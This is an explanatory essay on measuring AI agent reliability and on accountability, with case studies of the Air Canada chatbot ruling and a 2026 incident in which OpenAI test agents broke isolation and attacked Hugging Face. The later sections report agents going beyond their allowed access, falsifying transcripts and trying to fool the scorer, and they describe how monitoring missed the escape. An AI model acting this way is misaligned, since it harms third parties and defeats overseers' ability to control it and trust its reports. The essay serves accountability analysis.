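The researchers explain why they don't use the usual engineering definition of reliability, which is working without failure under stated conditions. What counts as a failure is often unclear, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. The conditions are also hard to state, because nobody can list the requests and web pages an agent will meet, and its surroundings keep changing. The researchers present their scheme as a provisional way to measure reliability until the field settles these questions, not as a new definition. After reviewers' comments, they considered changing the title to stress measurement, but kept it because other papers had already cited the study.

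They also considered calling the whole scheme "dependability", the umbrella term that Avižienis and colleagues used. They decided against it because dependability includes availability and ease of maintenance, which depend on the servers more than on the agent.

The study puts safety under reliability but scores it separately, so an agent cannot make up for harmful actions by being consistent. In practice, this prevents most of the confusion between safety and reliability that Leveson blamed for the Therac-25 accidents. The greater risk is that someone reads only the overall score and assumes that a "reliable" agent is safe.

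*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) arranges the terms differently. It surveys agents for power grids, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks.

| | Princeton study | Al-Refai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | One of four parts of reliability | Shares one dimension with reliability |
| Failure rate | Measured separately, as accuracy | Part of reliability |
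| Attacks | Left out | Part of robustness |
| Safety | Part of reliability, with a separate score | A dimension of its own |
| Accountability | Left out | A dimension of its own, with auditability |

Al-Refai and colleagues put reliability and robustness under one heading but define them separately. Reliability means behaving consistently within the intended operating conditions, with a failure rate low enough for the use. Robustness is about performance when something departs from those conditions. These definitions are closer to ordinary engineering usage. Al-Refai and colleagues ask developers to state the operating conditions, detect when the agent has left them and switch to something safe. A power company can do this for a grid it knows well, but it is much harder for a general assistant that may open any page on the web, the kind of agent GAIA tests.

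### Time horizons and the choice of a threshold

Neither arrangement determines how often an agent has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes that choice explicit by publishing results for two success rates, 50% and 80%. For each rate, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent's predicted chance of success falls to that rate. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve of success against task length and derives both estimates from it.

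If an agent's odds of success were even on a four-hour task and halved each time the task doubled in length, its horizons would be as follows.

| Required chance of success | Odds | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.4 minutes |

These figures are invented, but real 80% horizons are also much shorter than 50% ones, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. A company could truthfully advertise the agent above as able to do four-hour tasks, even though it would be right 99 times in 100 only on tasks of barely two minutes.

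A 50% horizon does not distinguish between agents like A and B. METR says real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a random task in that range eight times in a row was therefore at least a third. With an even chance on every task, it would have been 0.4%.

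The figures for newer models are very uncertain. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's more recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

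Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold has nothing to do with reliable performance, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if it required 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low standard for most work. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, and finds that it has grown in much the same way as the 50% one. At least on METR's tasks, a higher threshold affects what an agent can be trusted with today more than it affects the measured rate of progress.

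Progress on ordinary work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

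METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, by the calculation used for the Therac-25, and the GAIA benchmark has 165 tasks.

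They would accept much lower reliability from an agent whose work somebody checks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can still be useful to a programmer who reviews every change before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without review, even though its benchmark scores would be identical.

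## Two cases of accountability, an airline chatbot and a 2026 break-in by AI agents

If an agent that works without review refunds the wrong person, the customer needs to know who must correct the mistake. This is a question of accountability, which a reliability score doesn't measure. Two recent cases show how much harder it can be to decide who is responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and the dispute over who is responsible has only just reached a court.

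Cooper and colleagues took their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to find out whether EU institutions answer to anyone, so he needed a definition he could check particular arrangements against. His definition has seven elements, listed in the Air Canada table below.

Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor publishes. Consulting people in advance does not meet it either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, but a minister's ruined reputation is enough. He also accepts that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit.

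*Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies the idea to AI. It defines accountability as answerability, which requires three conditions: the actor recognises the forum's authority, the forum can question the actor, and the forum can limit the actor's power. Like *LAAF*, it includes the standards by which the forum judges. It also notes that accountability arrangements have different goals, from checking compliance to enforcing a penalty, so an arrangement that produces good reports may still be useless for enforcement.

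The records recommended in Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* would help an actor answer, because they connect what a system did with the human decisions behind it. But Kroll found that engineers lack some of the tools needed to make these connections.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers. Its chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page that explained this.

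Moffatt paid the full fare both ways and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023, after seeing a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly said something untrue or misleading, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result.

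Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often mistakenly attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

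The airline also said that Moffatt could have followed the link and read the correct policy. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

| Element of Bovens's definition | In *Moffatt* |
|---|---|
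| Actor and forum | Air Canada and the tribunal |
| Obligation | The airline had to respond or risk losing by default |
| Explanation and justification | It denied liability but did not explain how the chatbot worked |
| Conduct | Giving a customer wrong information about refunds |
| Questions | The tribunal could ask for evidence and draw conclusions from its absence |
| Judgment | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
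| Consequences | C$812.02 |

All seven elements are there, but the explanation is limited. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so nobody outside the company learned why the answer was wrong or how many other customers had received it. The most important record was one the customer had kept, and it was enough because the case depended on comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy.

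The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older, simpler kind. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a large language model. However, the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

### What METR could and could not ask

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according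 to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI had nearly all the records of what the agents did. It invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They reported this as a limitation, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller set.

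These records were unusually detailed, but METR estimates that they cover only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts also contain entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

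OpenAI also set the terms of METR's investigation, defining the dates and agreeing a list of seven questions, almost all about the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

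By Bovens's definition this was a weak form of accountability, because the obligation was self-imposed and the only consequence was publicity. The larger difficulty is that OpenAI had not asked the investigators to judge its own conduct, the fourth element of the definition, although they learned a great deal about what the agents had done.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI described more of its own conduct in two documents it published on the same day as METR's report. The dates below come from the longer one, OpenAI's technical report.

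| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to agents using such a board; on-call responders advised that the test could continue |
| 5–6 July | Staff dealt with a more serious compromise of the same internal service, but the leaders responsible did not know about the board or its significance |
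| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

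OpenAI's own wording is less consistent. Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says that they "could have". A court may care about the difference, because "should have" comes close to admitting a failure and "could have" means only that a better outcome was possible.

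The accounts quote the agents' reasoning at length but don't explain why the responders on 27 June thought the test could continue. Kroll's version of traceability would require a record of that decision and the reasons for it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

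### California's lawsuit

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general, one of the 15, misdescribed the model in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which states that OpenAI "released" it. METR reports that the main model was for internal research and not intended for release.

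California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a whole community shares.

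The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

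The state and the company also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal alert led to the discovery and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the attack while it was happening.

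California and OpenAI also dispute whether the company has answered the state's questions. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says it responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also said that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

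| Who asked for an account | Could they compel one? | Could they impose consequences? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | No | Only bad publicity | A report on the agents' behaviour |
| A committee of OpenAI's board | Presumably, inside the company | Presumably, inside the company | Oversight of the company's own review |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Not by letter alone | Only by going to court | An instruction to keep records |
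| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Only by going to court | A dispute over the answers, then a lawsuit |
| San Francisco Superior Court | Yes | Yes | No ruling yet |

Only the court has all the powers in Bovens's definition. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about what METR's free computing was worth. The total could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order about how it tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

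### A wrong answer and a disputed standard of care

*Moffatt* was a simple case. One company made one statement to one customer, who could prove what the statement said and how much money it cost. The company's own policy showed that the statement was wrong. Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for the chatbot, but nobody else could plausibly have been responsible for it.

The break-in involved hundreds of agents and several organisations. Outside researchers wrote the test, another company supplied software that OpenAI used in its test environment, and different teams at OpenAI saw different warnings. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, although one company chose to run the test and controlled the conditions. Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, is not the plaintiff, and any civil penalties would go to the government.

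There is also no agreed standard for how securely a company must isolate agents while it tests their hacking skills. To decide the nuisance claim, the court would in effect have to set one by weighing the possible harm from unsafe testing against the social value of the testing. OpenAI says other laboratories have the same problem. If so, the problem may be hard, or the whole industry may have been careless.

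The claim about misleading statements is closer to *Moffatt*, because it concerns whether what a company said matched what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring system it used for many of its other training runs and agents did not cover these tests. The state still has to prove what OpenAI promised and that its words would have misled people.

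### Whether "the model made an error" excuses anyone

Developers of machine learning systems often treat wrong answers as unavoidable because the systems are statistical. Cooper and colleagues see this as a modern version of the excuse that all software has bugs. They argue that developers should be answerable for whether a model is robust, and that testing for robustness would help set a standard of care.

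An error rate can even weaken the excuse. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about refunds a year and gets 1% of them wrong. The airline can't predict which customers will get a wrong answer, but it knows about 100 will. If each loses C$650, the total is C$65,000 a year. The airline chooses whether to pay for those mistakes, spend money on preventing them, or leave the customers to bear the cost, and it can explain that choice.

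Not every error is negligent. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and a company that tests well and corrects errors quickly might persuade a tribunal that it took reasonable care. Air Canada lost partly because it offered no such evidence. The EU's new product liability law is stricter, and a manufacturer can owe compensation under it without having been careless.

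Rare failures are harder to judge. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out on its own, the chance of none breaking out would be about 5%, by the same calculation as for the Therac-25.

This calculation does not capture the real risk, because the agents shared what they found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. Testing agents individually would have missed that. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents combined several unknown weaknesses to get out. This kind of isolation needs adversarial robustness against the system being tested.

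Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars one version of this excuse. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an airline blamed its chatbot in the way the tribunal described, that defence would therefore fail in California, and the court would not need to consider whether the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

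The law does not make such defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The court may have to decide how well the law fits a lawsuit by the state, which is suing on behalf of the public and not as the owner of a hacked computer. OpenAI has described the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it does not blame the agents in its public reply to the lawsuit.

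Whether the break-in was foreseeable is therefore likely to be a central dispute. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also calls cheating by models a long-standing problem and lists the warnings from May and June. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the break-in, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents had a known tendency to cheat when stuck, and OpenAI had given many of them tasks that might be impossible. It is easier to argue that an attack on Hugging Face in particular was unforeseeable than that any attempt to get out was.

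### Whether agents can answer for themselves

*Designing for Accountable Agents* proposes that software agents be able to give accounts of their own conduct and demand them from others. An agent designed to avoid penalties would put more effort into tasks it might have to answer for, and others could learn from its explanations.

The paper illustrates this with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late, and its operator asks why. The robot reports that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed this only if the current one was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and has the mapping drones fly more often. This delays their maintenance, and several stop working. The operator's supervisor then finds that the operator should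 have consulted a technician.

The robot's account is useful because it shows a bad rule that somebody can change. But the operator has to answer for the broken drones.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, opposes treating AI systems as responsible in their own right. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she argues that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and that nobody can currently build an AI system that responds to such losses as a person would. Companies could also use AI systems with legal personality as shell companies to escape their obligations. She thinks the complexity of AI systems is no excuse for a lack of accountability, since societies have long held banks and governments to account without understanding the brains of the people who run them.

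Bryson was writing years before the proposal for accountable agents, and the two positions are partly compatible. The proposal does not include legal personhood for agents, and it does not address how the organisations that build them should answer for them. For example, a robot could explain its route while its owner remained liable for the delay. The two positions differ mainly on whether anything that happens to an agent can count as a consequence for it, as the last element of Bovens's definition requires.

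The Hugging Face agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The prospect of a penalty did affect their behaviour, but it led many of them to look for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in doing so. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, and the check they feared did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Such attempts mean that an agent's own account needs checking against records the agent cannot change. They don't prove that agents can never be accountable, since people also hide things from auditors.

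Some agents restrained one another. One suggested emailing a stranger to ask for access to data and invited objections, and another rejected the idea. Bovens would class this as consultation because it took place before the act. Other agents dropped their doubts when a fellow agent told them to go ahead, even though that agent had no authority to approve the action. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi's first condition for accountability is that the actor recognises the forum's authority, and these agents could not reliably tell who had authority.

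After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the main model and blocked access to it. This was the closest thing to a penalty for any of the agents, but it also prevented METR from querying the model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either.
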